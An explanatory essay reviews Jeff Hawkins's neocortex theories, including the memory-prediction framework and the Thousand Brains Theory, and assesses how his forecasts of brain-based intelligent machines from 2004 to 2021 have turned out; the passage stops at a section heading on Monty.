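# Jeff Hawkins's forecasts of brain-based intelligent machines and how they turned out

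## What Hawkins means by a truly intelligent machine

Jeff Hawkins is an American computer engineer who created the PalmPilot, a handheld computer of the 1990s, and then turned to brain theory. Since 2004 he has argued that truly intelligent machines will come from understanding the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which he considers the seat of intelligence. He has forecast when scientists would understand it and when machines that work on its principles would arrive, and he has said that no other route leads to intelligence. These claims depend on his own definition of "intelligent", which includes a mouse but excludes a chess computer that beats the world champion.

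Hawkins earned a degree in electrical engineering from Cornell in 1979 and went to work for Intel. In 1981 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rejected his application to study brains as a first step toward building intelligent machines. In 1986 he began graduate work in biophysics at Berkeley. He then returned to industry and founded Palm Computing and Handspring, partly hoping that business would pay for the science. In August 2002 he started the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, a research center for theories of the neocortex. In 2004 he published his first book on the subject, *On Intelligence*, written with the science writer Sandra Blakeslee. He co-founded Numenta, a company that develops brain theory and software, in 2005. In 2021 he published *A Thousand Brains*, about the theory he and his colleagues had reached by then.

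### The memory-prediction framework

One day in April 1986, Hawkins sat in his office wondering what a brain does when it understands something without acting on it. He looked around at the chairs, posters and pencils and asked himself what would happen if a blue coffee cup he had never seen before appeared among them. He would notice it, but he wondered how neurons could become active to mark the cup as new without doing the same for the hundreds of other things in the room. He reasoned that his brain had been predicting the whole room from memory, mostly outside his awareness, and that he would notice the cup because it didn't match the prediction.

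Hawkins and Blakeslee turned this into the memory-prediction framework, the theory that the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. A tune shows how this is supposed to work. The cortex stores the tune as a sequence of intervals between notes, which is why people recognize "Somewhere over the Rainbow" in a key they have never heard it in. A few notes are enough to bring back the rest. To predict the next note, the cortex combines the stored interval with the latest input. If the last note was a C and a major third comes next, it predicts an E, and the listener notices the next note only if it is something else.

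The same thing happens at many levels. In vision, cells in the lowest cortical region respond to a tiny patch of the scene, so their activity changes with every eye movement, about three times a second. Several regions higher, some cells stay active for as long as a friend's face is anywhere in view. Information about the scene flows up this hierarchy, and predictions flow back down. Hawkins took from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle the idea that every area of the cortex runs the same basic algorithm, whether it handles sight, touch or language. This idea matters a lot to an engineer because it means there is only one algorithm to find and copy.

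Hawkins and Blakeslee acknowledge that many scientists had written about prediction in the brain before 2004. They went further, claiming that prediction is the main function of the neocortex and the foundation of intelligence, with behavior as a by-product.

### What the Thousand Brains Theory added

The 2004 framework works better for a tune than for a cup, because the notes of a tune come in a fixed order. The sensations from touching a cup have no fixed order, because they depend on how the finger moves. A finger sliding up the side meets the lip, while one sliding sideways meets the handle. To predict the next sensation, the cortex has to know where on the cup the finger is and how it is moving.

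Hawkins dates the breakthrough on this problem to early 2016. In a December 2017 talk at MIT, *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, he proposed that sensory regions of the neocortex process two inputs. One is the sensation itself, which was already known. The other is the location of the sensed feature relative to the object, such as "on the rim of the cup" rather than "thirty centimeters in front of me".

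Each location is defined within what Hawkins calls a reference frame, a map-like structure that stores where the parts of an object or idea lie in relation to one another. The grid lines on a town map are a reference frame. As the finger moves, the cortex updates the finger's location in the cup's reference frame, looks up what it has learned about that location, and predicts what the finger will feel there. If the finger reaches a new chip in the rim, the prediction fails and the cortex updates its model of the cup.

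The Thousand Brains Theory gets its name from Hawkins's claim that each cortical column learns its own models of objects. The human neocortex contains about 150,000 of these columns, small vertical units that he takes to be the repeated building block of intelligence. In his theory, the brain therefore has thousands of models of a coffee cup, some learned through the fingertips and others through the eyes. One fingertip on a smooth curve could be touching a cup, a bowl or a vase. When five fingers touch five places, the columns that receive their input each have a list of possible objects, and they use long-range connections to settle on the object that fits every list. Hawkins calls this voting, and it explains how a person can identify a cup in a single grasp, without tracing its outline.

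Hawkins extends the scheme to mathematics, language and politics, where the "movement" takes place inside a reference frame for ideas and thinking consists of activating one location after another. This part of the theory is more speculative, and he says it rests partly on logical deduction.

### Two definitions, seventeen years apart

In 2004 Hawkins and Blakeslee measured intelligence by "the predictive ability of a hierarchical memory" and rejected any measure based on how humanlike a machine's behavior is. They therefore proposed building an intelligent machine by attaching a set of senses, which need not resemble human ones, to a hierarchical memory that works on the same principles as the cortex. The machine would be trained by repetition, much as people teach children, with no facts or rules programmed in.

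By 2021 Hawkins had a different formula: intelligence is "the ability of a system to learn a model of the world." He gave four attributes that a machine must have to qualify:

1. Learning continuously. The machine keeps updating its model while it works, and new learning does not erase old learning.
2. Learning via movement. It learns by moving its sensors and seeing how the input changes. The movement can be virtual, as when a program goes from one web page to another.
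3. Many models. Knowledge of any one thing is spread over many complementary models, which vote.
4. Using reference frames to store knowledge. These have to be general-purpose frames that could hold a stapler or a cat as easily as a chessboard.

He called the list "a minimum, or baseline" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field's term for machines that learn new tasks quickly and solve new problems flexibly. He expected people to disagree with his choices. He also changed his recipe, which now has three parts: a physical or virtual body, a few functions taken from the older parts of the brain, such as basic movements, and an equivalent of the neocortex.

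The two definitions seem closely related, since a model of the world produces the predictions, but the smart car that serves as the main example in the 2004 book would fail the later one. The car's memory learns about roads and traffic and never needs to know about elevators. Once the car was fully trained, its engineers could permanently freeze its memory so that every car they produced behaved alike. Hawkins raised no doubt that such a car would be an intelligent machine. In 2021 he criticized deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, for the same limitation, because the networks stop learning once they are put into service.

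The 2021 list also differs from the 2004 book in requiring movement. The earlier book describes a "weather brain" that observes a continent through fixed stations about fifty miles apart, which may not meet that requirement. Hawkins still uses a weather machine as an example in the later book, so presumably switching from one station to another counts as moving a sensor.

The definitions also differ in form. The first measures intelligence by how well a memory predicts, but sets no threshold for counting as intelligent. The second is closer to a checklist. Hawkins compares it to asking whether a machine contains a general-purpose computer. The chip in a toaster either is one or isn't, however weak it is, and the only sure way to find out is to look inside.

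Hawkins has consistently held that judging whether a machine is intelligent requires looking at how it works inside. If "intelligent" simply meant "works like a neocortex", his claim that only brain-based machines will be intelligent would be true by definition and forecast nothing. His definition is somewhat broader. He allows machines to implement the four attributes differently from a brain, and he thinks it almost certain that birds and octopuses, which have no neocortex, have reference frames of some sort. But he infers those reference frames from the animals' complex behavior, which is in tension with his view that behavior cannot settle whether something is intelligent. The fair reading is that he accepts behavior as evidence of intelligence but not as the criterion for it. That still leaves room for dispute over any machine that behaves impressively and works in an unfamiliar way.

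### Why he rejects the Turing test and human-level AI

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a computer must be intelligent if it can fool a human questioner into taking it for a person. Hawkins and Blakeslee reject this test. They argue that intelligence does not require behavior, since a person can lie in the dark and understand things without doing anything. They also argue that a program can produce the right behavior without understanding anything. Eliza, an early program that imitated a psychoanalyst by turning people's statements back into questions, fooled some of its users.

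Hawkins had built such a system himself. In 1987, after watching a company offer a neural network for handwriting recognition at a million dollars a license, he went home and designed a recognizer in two days with conventional methods. He says it worked nothing like a brain, but it worked well and became the basis of Graffiti, the text entry system on the first Palm devices.

He also agreed with the philosopher John Searle about the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that nothing in the room understands Chinese. But Hawkins added that the room would understand if it contained a memory system like the cortex's that could predict the next characters and the next events in the story. His remark is relevant to language models, which begin their training by predicting the next piece of text.

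Hawkins also objected to the Turing test on practical grounds. To converse like a human on every subject, a machine would need most of a human's emotions and experiences, and something like a human life. These depend on the body and on older parts of the brain as well as on the neocortex. Hawkins thought that giving a machine all this would be extremely hard and "quite pointless". He therefore expected truly intelligent machines to fail the Turing test and didn't see that as a problem.

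Hawkins also called human-level intelligence a false goal in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, where he counted a dog as intelligent. The earlier book contains a reason to think the human level is arbitrary. The width of the mother's pelvis, the energy a brain burns and the slowness of neurons all limit the size of human brains, and none of these limits applies to silicon. Hawkins expected machines to eventually surpass humans in speed and memory, but he did not think anything special happens at the human level.

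In 2021 Hawkins used "AGI" and "truly intelligent machines" interchangeably, which somewhat obscures his meaning, because many readers take AGI to mean a machine as capable as a person. He described two ways of pursuing it. One is to beat humans at one task after another and hope that this adds up to general ability. The other, which he preferred, is to aim for flexibility first. Success with this approach could be a machine with the abilities of a five-year-old child "or even a dog."

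### Three test cases

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is not intelligent by either definition. Hawkins and Blakeslee say that it won by being millions of times faster than a human and that it "played chess yet didn't understand chess". People had programmed it for that one game, and although searching through future moves is arguably a kind of prediction, its predictions did not come from a hierarchical memory trained on experience. A chess computer does slightly better against the 2021 list, since Hawkins grants that it has a reference frame, the board. That frame has two dimensions and sixty-four locations, which is enough for chess but not for learning how a cat behaves.

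A dog qualifies both times, though it could never pass a Turing test. It has a neocortex, and Hawkins counts every mammal as an intelligent, general-purpose learner. He includes even the mouse, because its brain is small but complete.

A small brain-based machine with one narrow job, such as a device with a cortex-like memory that watches a factory pump and learns to anticipate faults, is hard to classify. It counts as intelligent by Hawkins's 2004 account, in which he and Blakeslee expected intelligent machines to range from "simple, single-application systems" to superhuman ones. By his 2021 account, it counts only if it has all four attributes, though its experience may be limited to a pump. It would then be intelligent in the way a mouse is, but less so. It would not qualify if it could no longer learn, if its sensor could not move even virtually, or if its reference frame worked only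 for pumps.

Hawkins never set human-level AI as his target, so none of his forecasts can be scored by when AI reached that level. A modest product with a working cortical memory would fulfill the earlier forecasts. Forecasts made under the 2021 list require a machine with all four attributes, so a pump monitor that fulfilled an earlier forecast could leave the later ones unfulfilled for decades. Even if a system outperformed people at nearly everything, someone would have to examine how it works before it could settle either kind of forecast.

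## When the neocortex would be understood

Since he decided to study the neocortex around 1980, Hawkins has held that people can build intelligent machines after they understand how it works, "but not before". Any date he gives for the machines therefore depends on when he expects the neocortex to be understood.

His confidence about the theory goes back to the same period. As a young engineer at Intel, he wrote to the company's chairman, Gordon Moore, to propose a research group on how the brain works, starting with just himself. He later summarized the letter as saying he was "confident we can figure this out". Intel's chief scientist, Ted Hoff, turned him down because he didn't think anyone would manage it in the foreseeable future. In 2004 Hawkins conceded that Hoff had been right. Twenty-five years had passed, and people were just starting to make significant progress.

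### The poll and the turning point

By 2004 Hawkins thought the wait was nearly over. At neuroscience conferences he liked to go around the room and ask everyone how long it would be before they had "a working theory of cortex". Hawkins and Blakeslee give the results near the end of *On Intelligence*:

| Answer | Share of the room |
|---|---|
| "Never" or "we already have one" | Under 5% |
| 5 to 10 years | About 5% |
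| 10 to 50 years, or "within my lifetime" | Half of the rest |
| 50 to 200 years, or "not within my lifetime" | The remainder |

Hawkins wrote, "I side with the optimists," but didn't specify which ones. If he meant the small group that said five to ten years, he expected a theory between 2009 and 2014. It is fairer to assume he meant the larger group, because he adds that he had felt since 1979 that someone could solve the puzzle in his lifetime. In that case, his forecast runs until 2054 and is still open, but a window that wide doesn't commit him to much.

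The machine learning researcher Michael Jordan was less optimistic than Hawkins. In IEEE Spectrum's *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, he said that an understanding of the brain's deep principles was "decades or even hundreds of years" away. He said that nobody had any idea how neurons store information or what algorithms they run.

When Hawkins described his poll again in 2019, he said the typical answer was 50 to 100 years. That fits only the pessimistic half of the 2004 figures, in which the median answer would have been about 50 years. He may have been thinking of other meetings, but the 2004 account is the better one to use because it is more detailed and closer to the event. The later account also makes his own progress look faster by comparison.

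The poll has also been mistaken for a forecast about machines. A 2006 slide summary of the book lists "10-50 years / within my lifetime" as the date for intelligent machines, but in the book those words are other people's answer to the poll about a theory of cortex. Hawkins wrote a few lines later that he was "hesitant to predict" when the age of intelligent machines would come.

He was less hesitant about the state of the science. Theoretical neuroscience had progressed slowly for decades, he wrote, but was now "at the turning point" and about to advance quickly. He said progress could be rapid if the memory-prediction framework was the right model, but warned that some details were certain to be wrong and that a mature theory would take years.

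The takeoff is hard to find in what followed. In 2004 Hawkins quoted a 1979 essay by Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who complained that brain science had plenty of data and no "broad framework of ideas". Hawkins said this was still true. In 2021 he quoted the essay again and said that the complaint was, overall, still true, and that it sometimes felt as if researchers were getting further from understanding the brain. He made an exception for his own team, which he believed had found Crick's framework, though only in 2016.

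### "Less than five years"

In December 2014, Hawkins said at the SVForum iHuman conference in San Mateo, California, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years." The kind of forecast he was making depends on what he meant by "this."

The remark comes from a report in the trade publication EE Times, and the 33rd Square blog post *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* quotes it at greatest length. Hawkins first says that once people understand the principles of the neocortex, they can modify them without having to stay true to biology. He says there is still "so much to learn about the basics of how biology works" and calls progress "incremental but also exponential". He then gives the five-year forecast, ending the sentence with "I believe".

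Just before making the forecast, Hawkins was talking about working out how the neocortex works. He also told the conference, "I'm trying to reverse engineer the neocortex." The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who gave a keynote at the same event, connected this goal to the forecast by using the five-year remark to complete his title, *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*.

Hawkins was probably talking about reverse engineering the cortex, though the other reading has some basis. EE Times introduced the quotation with his belief that reverse engineering the cortex was the fastest way to intelligent machines. Right after the quotation, the reporter reassured anyone for whom "enlightened machines in the next five years" was too much. But that phrase is the reporter's, and a press report can join sentences that a speaker said minutes apart, so their order doesn't settle the matter. "Finish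 this off" also suits a research project already under way better than a machine nobody had started to build.

Other outlets removed the ambiguity. The headline at 33rd Square was "Thinking and Reasoning Computers in Five Years". Gospel Herald's *Palm Computing and Numenta Founder Jeff Hawkins Says True Machine Intelligence* reported that Hawkins expected Numenta to "successfully produce the first computers which can think and reason on their own". The same words appear in the blog post, and neither article supports them with a quotation from Hawkins. Gospel Herald also omitted his "I believe" and told readers to expect the finished technology by 2020.

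The five years ran out in December 2019. The remark was wrong as a forecast of thinking computers, since nobody had built a brain-based machine that could think and reason. It was also wrong, though much less so, about reverse engineering the neocortex. Fourteen months before the deadline, the New York Times article excerpted in *A major milestone for Numenta* (2018) described Hawkins and his small team as "well on their way to cracking the problem". They were about to present research that, he said, explained the inner workings of cortical columns. If he was right, that was a substantial result, but the reverse engineering was still unfinished.

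Hawkins also made the forecast more than a year before he had the idea he now considers the key to the whole problem. He was right that something important was coming, but he can't have known well how much was missing, which is a reason to discount any later statement that only details remain.

### The breakthrough, and what it left out

Hawkins and his team first asked how neurons make the simpler kind of prediction, that of the next note in a melody. He found his answer on the day before Thanksgiving in 2010. More than 90 percent of the synapses on a typical cortical neuron are too far from the cell body to make it fire. But when about twenty neighboring synapses receive input together, they start a small spike that travels down the dendrite and brings the cell close to firing. Hawkins proposed that this small spike is the prediction. When the expected input arrives, a cell primed by such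 a spike fires slightly before its neighbors and keeps them from firing, so a predicted input activates far fewer cells than an unexpected one. In his team's simulations, twenty thousand such neurons learned thousands of sequences, and the memory still worked after 30 percent of them had died.

Predicting what a moving finger will feel took longer. The team gave its circuit a signal that meant "move left" or "move right" and built a small robot arm that used it, but anything closer to real movement needed too much training. In late February 2016, while holding a coffee cup, Hawkins realized that the missing signal was the finger's location on the cup. The first paper on the idea did not work out how neurons could create a reference frame. Just before submitting it, he added a suggestion to look at the entorhinal cortex, an older part of the brain whose grid cells track where an animal is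 in its surroundings.

In 2019 Hawkins said that the breakthrough had come about three years earlier and that no big mystery remained. In 2021 he wrote, "We do not yet have a complete theory of the brain—far from it." He compared his position to Darwin's, who had the theory of evolution long before anyone knew how genes worked. His team had spent more than three years working out the implications of the 2016 idea and was still not done. The two statements are consistent if he meant in 2019 that the framework was settled and only details remained.

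*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025; revised August 2026) lists what the earlier theory had not explained. That theory had no detailed proposal for the connections that run up and down between cortical regions. It gave no role to the thalamus, through which the neocortex receives all its driving input from the rest of the brain. It did not explain how the cortex learns objects made of other objects, such as a mug with a logo.

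Someone who tilts their head by twenty degrees can still read, although almost all of the rotation reaches the retina uncorrected, so something between the eye and the brain's model of the text must turn the image back. In their new proposals, Hawkins and his co-authors suggest that the thalamus does this separately for each column, by choosing which of several inputs to pass on. To explain how the brain represents a mug with a logo, they suggest that a lower region models the logo, a higher one models the mug, and the two link their models point by point as the eye moves. This would let a person learn a logo that bends in the middle without relearning the logo itself.

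Parts of this are still incomplete. The paper has no detailed proposal for how the thalamus would determine the angle of the logo relative to the mug, and it offers only a "best guess" about size. If these questions were still open in 2026, a 2019 claim that no big mystery remained was premature.

The revision also moves further from the book in which Hawkins announced the turning point, keeping its idea of prediction but dropping its account of hierarchy. In 2004 he thought the key to the neocortex was its hierarchical structure, in which low regions handled fragments and regions several levels up recognized whole objects. He and his colleagues now say that even the lowest regions recognize whole objects, and they prefer the word "heterarchy" for an arrangement in which regions work in parallel as well as in sequence.

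### What the evidence supports

In 2021, Hawkins said that the idea of reference frames in the neocortex had "not been thoroughly tested", but that he had "no hesitation describing this idea as a fact". He argued that a correct theory has to satisfy a long list of constraints from anatomy and behavior, much as a crossword answer has to fit the words that cross it. An answer that fits only one crossing word could easily be wrong, but each further word it fits makes it more certain.

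The crossword argument is a decent reason to take an idea seriously but a weaker reason to call it a fact. It works only if no other answer fits the same squares, and neuroscientists keep proposing other answers. In *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (2025), George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also assign precise jobs to the layers and columns of the cortex and to the thalamic pathway. They derive their circuit from a different model, which had done well on vision benchmarks, and use the circuit to explain several visual illusions. Dileep George knows Hawkins's approach well, having co-founded Numenta with him, and now works at Google DeepMind.

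Experimental support for Hawkins's account is uneven. The general claim that the brain learns a predictive model of the world is well supported, and Hawkins notes that neuroscientists now commonly say so. The dendrite spikes in his account of the neuron are real, and researchers commonly observe that surprising inputs set off more activity than expected ones. These findings do not settle whether the spikes are predictions in the sense he means.

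The support for reference frames is indirect. Experimenters have found movement signals arriving in the deep layers of the cortex, as the theory requires, even in the primary visual area. Several teams have reported activity like that of grid cells in parts of the neocortex. In the result that Hawkins and colleagues consider most notable, Yu and colleagues found in 2025 that people's parietal cortex had a grid-like response to the positions of colored circles within a larger object. This is close to what the theory predicts, but it comes from one region, and nobody knows which cortical layer produced it.

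Grid cells also look more suitable for the job than they once did. Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, recorded them in mice that were navigating by their own sense of movement. The cells switched between several reference frames within a single trial, rather than keeping to one global map, and re-anchored to an object that mattered for the task. Hawkins proposes that each column has a mechanism that can attach a map to an object, but the experiment gives no evidence on whether columns have one.

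Hawkins and colleagues say there is "no conclusive evidence" for the strong claim that every column in the neocortex uses reference frames to model objects. They say the same about grid cells in the deep layer where the theory places them. In 2021 Hawkins stated as fact what his own group's paper presents as a testable prediction. Their explanation for the delay is reasonable. Experimenters would have to record from many cells deep in the cortex of an awake animal while it explores an object it already knows, and identifying a grid cell usually takes minutes.

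The theory is hard to refute because Hawkins and his co-authors would count grid cells throughout the cortex as strong support, but if experimenters found none, they would conclude only that the cortex builds its reference frames in some other way. The newer proposals are easier to refute. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge only when it belongs to a particular side of an object. The theory predicts that such a cell will keep firing when a familiar object rotates, even though the edge's orientation on the retina changes.

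Everything else depends on the cortex being uniform, which is also in dispute. Hawkins and his co-authors base their account mainly on the first two visual areas. They acknowledge that findings vary with species, sense and method, but say they believe the same principles hold everywhere. A brain researcher who reviewed Hawkins's 2021 book for *The Humanist* accepted the repeating units but doubted what they show. Some bird neuroscientists argue that growing a lot of general-purpose tissue by repetition takes little genetic information, but isn't the best way to produce intelligence. Birds do clever things with nut-sized brains and no cortex. Mind Matters' *A Thousand Brains — or a Thousand Theories?* (2021) similarly objects that it isn't clear what the neocortex does that the equivalent systems in birds and octopuses can't.

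The reviewer had other reasons for thinking Hawkins had not found the big picture. The cortex is so entangled with the older parts of the brain that it's hard to see how it could work alone. The book's account of how columns vote took up "a rather vague page and a half", although recordings suggest that the circuits between distant areas matter as much as those within a column. Hawkins also left out what people learn from one another. The 2025 paper partly answers the complaint about long-range circuits but doesn't address social learning.

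Hawkins also has supporters in neuroscience. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called the 2021 book "thoughtful and original, erudite and visionary" in an endorsement reposted on Upcarta. Researchers outside Hawkins's group have taken up the theory, and *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) calls its arrival exciting because it gave the cortical column a function. The theory is worth testing, but the software his group has built on it doesn't provide that test. The group's program in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) recognizes complex three-dimensional objects, but it is not meant to work in a biologically realistic way. Evidence about real columns has to come from recordings in animals and people, and Hawkins and his co-authors expect more definitive results, for or against, "over the coming years".

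## When brain-based machines would arrive

In 2004 Hawkins urged students to start building cortex-like memories at once rather than wait for a finished theory of the neocortex. He thought anyone who waited until the theory was certain would start too late. His forecasts therefore concern machines that people could build with a partial understanding of the neocortex, and he hedged some of them much more than others.

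### The forecasts of 2004

Hawkins and Blakeslee introduce the subject with a cautionary example. Someone at a conference announces that a new technology will be in every home in four years. Four years become eight, people dismiss the idea, and around then it takes off. Hawkins expected intelligent machines to follow the same pattern. He said he was reluctant to be specific because he knew how easy it is to underestimate how long such things take.

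He still gave some dates. If enough people worked on the problem, he wrote, they might have useful prototypes and simulations of the cortex "within just a few years". He hoped that within ten years intelligent machines would be one of the hottest areas of technology and science. In the epilogue he predicted, with no "if" or "I hope", that sometime in the next ten years people would start "the Intels and Microsofts of a new industry built on hierarchical memories".

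He was bolder in *Jeff Hawkins, Innovator*, an interview that internetnews.com published the week the book came out. After saying he was "being very cautious", he predicted, "I think 10 years from now this will be huge industry, going gangbusters." The only condition he gave was how quickly people got started. He said he knew how to build the machines and that the remaining work was practical engineering, "not fundamental work".

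### Eighty hard drives

One piece of that engineering was memory, and Hawkins and Blakeslee estimated how much a machine would need. They assumed that the human cortex has 32 trillion synapses. Two bits per synapse allow four possible values, and a byte holds eight bits, which gives

32 trillion × 2 ÷ 8 = 8 trillion bytes.

In 2004, a personal computer's hard drive held about 100 billion bytes, so eighty of them could hold as much as a human cortex. Hawkins and Blakeslee called the numbers rough guesses. They argued that a laboratory could now build such a memory, which it could not have done ten years earlier, and that many applications would need much less than a whole human cortex.

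The estimate is probably too low because it includes the strength of each synapse but not which cells the synapse connects. An address that identifies one cell among tens of billions takes about 35 bits, and a program that stored every address in full would need roughly 150 trillion bytes. The difference hardly matters, because drives improved so fast. By late 2014 Seagate was shipping a hard drive that held 8 trillion bytes. One of these drives could hold the amount in the original estimate, and about twenty could hold the larger amount.

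Running a cortex is harder than storing one, and Hawkins and Blakeslee thought the wiring might be the biggest technical obstacle. A cortical cell may connect to five or ten thousand others, while the wires on a chip lie in a few flat layers and can't cross within a layer. Hawkins and Blakeslee proposed sharing wires, as a telephone network does. Signals travel much faster through wires than through axons, so one wire could carry the signals of many axons.

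Neither problem held Numenta back, because it never built anything close to that size.

### HTM and Grok

Numenta called both its theory and its software hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM. Its commercial product, Grok, monitored streams of data, predicted what would come next and raised an alert when something unusual happened. According to notes on Hawkins's 2012 talk *Computing Like the Brain*, the customer supplied a stream of data and specified what to predict, how often, and how far ahead.

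Grok first turned each reading into a long string of bits, most of them inactive. The Register's *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014) describes a version with about 2,000 bits, of which about 2 percent are active. Similar readings share some of their active bits. Two unrelated patterns with forty active bits each will share fewer than one on average (40 × 40 ÷ 2,000 = 0.8), so even a modest overlap is a good sign that two readings are alike. Because chance overlap is so small, the system can also recognize a pattern from about ten of its active bits, which lets it tolerate gaps.

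A sequence memory then learned which patterns tended to follow which. Hawkins compared this to listening to a musician for several days until you know her style well enough to notice if she changes it or starts making more mistakes. He used the system to predict hourly energy use and stock trading volumes. By 2014, Numenta was selling Grok to detect anomalies in servers on Amazon's cloud.

In a 2013 interview, *How to Build a Digital Brain*, Hawkins said Grok's network had 60,000 neurons, which made it roughly a thousand times smaller than a mouse's brain and a million times smaller than a person's. He called it "not super-intelligent" but was very confident that its sequence memory was the core of all intelligence. Eight years later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, he said a single cortical column has a hundred thousand neurons. By that figure, Grok's whole network was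 smaller than one of the brain's 150,000 columns.

By the 2004 method of counting, a network of that size needs at most 150 megabytes, even with ten thousand synapses on every cell. That is less than 0.2 percent of the capacity of a 2004 hard drive, so memory was clearly not the obstacle.

Numenta lacked a design for the rest of the cortex. Hawkins told The Register that his work so far covered "maybe 5 per cent of how humans learn". He said Grok was pure sensor, like an ear that never gets a chance to move, and he expected to start work on movement during the coming year. In the same year as the interview, he told a conference that his team would "finish this off" in less than five years. He also told The Register that progress was accelerating and that its parts were compounding, which is presumably why he expected to finish the rest so quickly. But he was still two years away from the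 location signal, and his 2004 claim that no fundamental work remained had been wrong.

### How the 2004 forecasts stood in 2014

The forecast of prototypes came true, but it was a safe one. When Hawkins made it, a graduate student at his institute already had a working program, and anyone could download the source code. Useful products took longer. Grok was in practical use by the early 2010s, which stretches the meaning of "just a few years", though in his defense Hawkins never said how many people would be enough.

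Grok also did a different job from those Hawkins and Blakeslee had picked out. They had named speech recognition, vision and smart cars as obvious early uses, and expected cortex-like memories to improve speech recognition "in the near term". By 2014 the big internet companies were making progress on language and images with deep learning. The Register found that HTM still had no convincing application that other methods couldn't match.

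AI had become a hot field by 2014. Google had bought the British company DeepMind and the start-up of the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and Facebook had hired Yann LeCun, another leader of the field. Hawkins deserves some credit for expecting this in 2004, when he was describing the decline of AI and the "rise and fall of neural networks". But most of the excitement was about neural networks, which he had said were the wrong framework for building intelligent machines. Brain-based machines, which were what he meant by "intelligent machines", were a side interest. IBM and the US defense research agency DARPA were working on putting his ideas into chips, according to The Register, and some software companies had adapted the ideas.

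The forecast about new Intels and Microsofts is harder to score because it only requires someone to start the companies. There were two candidates within the ten years. Numenta was founded in 2005, and its co-founder Dileep George left in 2010 to start Vicarious, which by 2014 had recently raised $40 million from investors including Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. But the forecast failed, because a company can only be the Intel of an industry that exists, and in late 2026 there is still no large industry built on hierarchical memories. The version in the internetnews.com interview failed more clearly, because Hawkins predicted a huge industry by 2014 and there was only one small company, Numenta, with a product for monitoring servers. GigaOm's *In Search of the Universal Algorithm* (2014) described Numenta as settling in after "some early hiccups".

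### The conditional forecast of 2019

Hawkins's next long-range forecast comes from his first interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Jeff Hawkins*, in mid-2019. Fridman asked how far people were from solving intelligence. Hawkins called it a crazy question because no one can predict the future, then gave an answer with two branches.

Hawkins said the timing depended on whether he did his job correctly over the next five years, which meant convincing other people that his ideas were right and showing machine learning researchers that they should pay attention to them. If he did, "then we're definitely in an under 20 year time frame." If no one read his group's papers, or he turned out to be wrong "or something like that", his answer was "I don't know. But it's not 50 years."

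Hawkins said "definitely" only about the first case. Counting from the interview, the deadline for the condition was mid-2024, and the deadline for the forecast is mid-2039. He compared the process to the spread of electric cars, which he thought would take about twenty years worldwide, so he seems to have had in mind the time a known technology takes to catch on. Later in the conversation he said he thought true machine intelligence would come in his lifetime, and added, "you never know."

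A forum post from the same year leaves the condition out of its title, *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*. The text includes the condition but describes the forecast as being about machines with "human-like intelligence". Hawkins hadn't described it that way, and a few minutes after making the forecast he called human-level intelligence a false goal.

Hawkins had a fairly modest standard for whether he had persuaded machine learning researchers by mid-2024. He told Fridman that senior people in the field would say they needed other approaches and should perhaps look to the brain, and then someone would start "a little project on the side".

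Hawkins was already well respected before the five years began. Andrew Ng, who had led Google's deep learning project, told The Register in 2014 that Hawkins had inspired countless AI researchers. Hinton said he had "great insights" about what the brain must be computing, but called his actual algorithms "disappointing". George thought *On Intelligence* was largely right, but still left to try a more mathematical approach. To meet the 2019 condition, Hawkins also needed to change what people built.

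There is little sign that Hawkins persuaded machine learning researchers. The leading AI systems of mid-2024 all came from deep learning, and the first program built on the Thousand Brains Theory came from his own group. Numenta had meanwhile moved toward the mainstream by applying some brain principles to existing deep learning networks, as Hawkins told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021. It mainly used sparsity, which means that most neurons are inactive at any moment and most possible connections don't exist. He said this had made such networks ten to a hundred times faster. Adopting sparsity would give machine learning researchers more efficient deep learning, which is not what he was trying to persuade them of in 2019.

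The forum post is a good example of a sympathetic reaction. The blogger was impressed and became slightly more inclined to expect brain-based AI soon, but thought the detailed mechanisms of grid cells looked like an "ingenious workaround for the limitations of biology" that engineers might have no reason to copy. A reader who agrees can accept much of Hawkins's neuroscience and still build AI that isn't modeled on the brain.

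I would call the condition unmet, though a generous judge could find a side project somewhere that satisfies it.

But the obscurity Hawkins described as the alternative to triumph didn't happen either, since people read his papers and kept inviting him to talk. He had given no date for the polite interest he received, so his "under 20 years" forecast no longer applies, and the absence of a brain-based machine by 2039 would not refute it. Only his "not 50 years" forecast remains, and it runs to 2069.

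The condition also partly overlapped with the outcome. The surest way to persuade machine learning researchers is to show them a brain-based machine that outperforms theirs, and by then much of the forecast would already have come true.

### "We know enough to build this"

By August 2021, when the Lex Fridman Podcast released its second interview with him, Hawkins no longer made the timing depend on other people. Fridman asked how hard it would be to find the "mini brain" that evolution had copied across the cortex. "Well, today, we know enough to build this," Hawkins said. He said that some engineering problems remained, but that his company was working on them and had a roadmap. He said the work would not take decades, and he thought "a few years, optimistically" was possible.

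The two forecasts are about different things, which explains the apparent jump from "under 20 years". The 2019 forecast was about solving intelligence and getting a whole field to change course. In 2021 he was answering a question about the basic unit, the equivalent of a cortical column, which his own team could build without convincing anyone. He expected decades of hardware innovation to follow.

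Hawkins had made nearly the same claim in 2004, that only engineering remained, so it deserves some suspicion. He had better grounds the second time, because he had an account of how the cortex handles location. But he told Fridman in the same interview that he worried he might be wrong that each column is an independent modeling system. A column might hold only part of a model of a coffee cup, and then his team would be copying the wrong unit.

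### Monty

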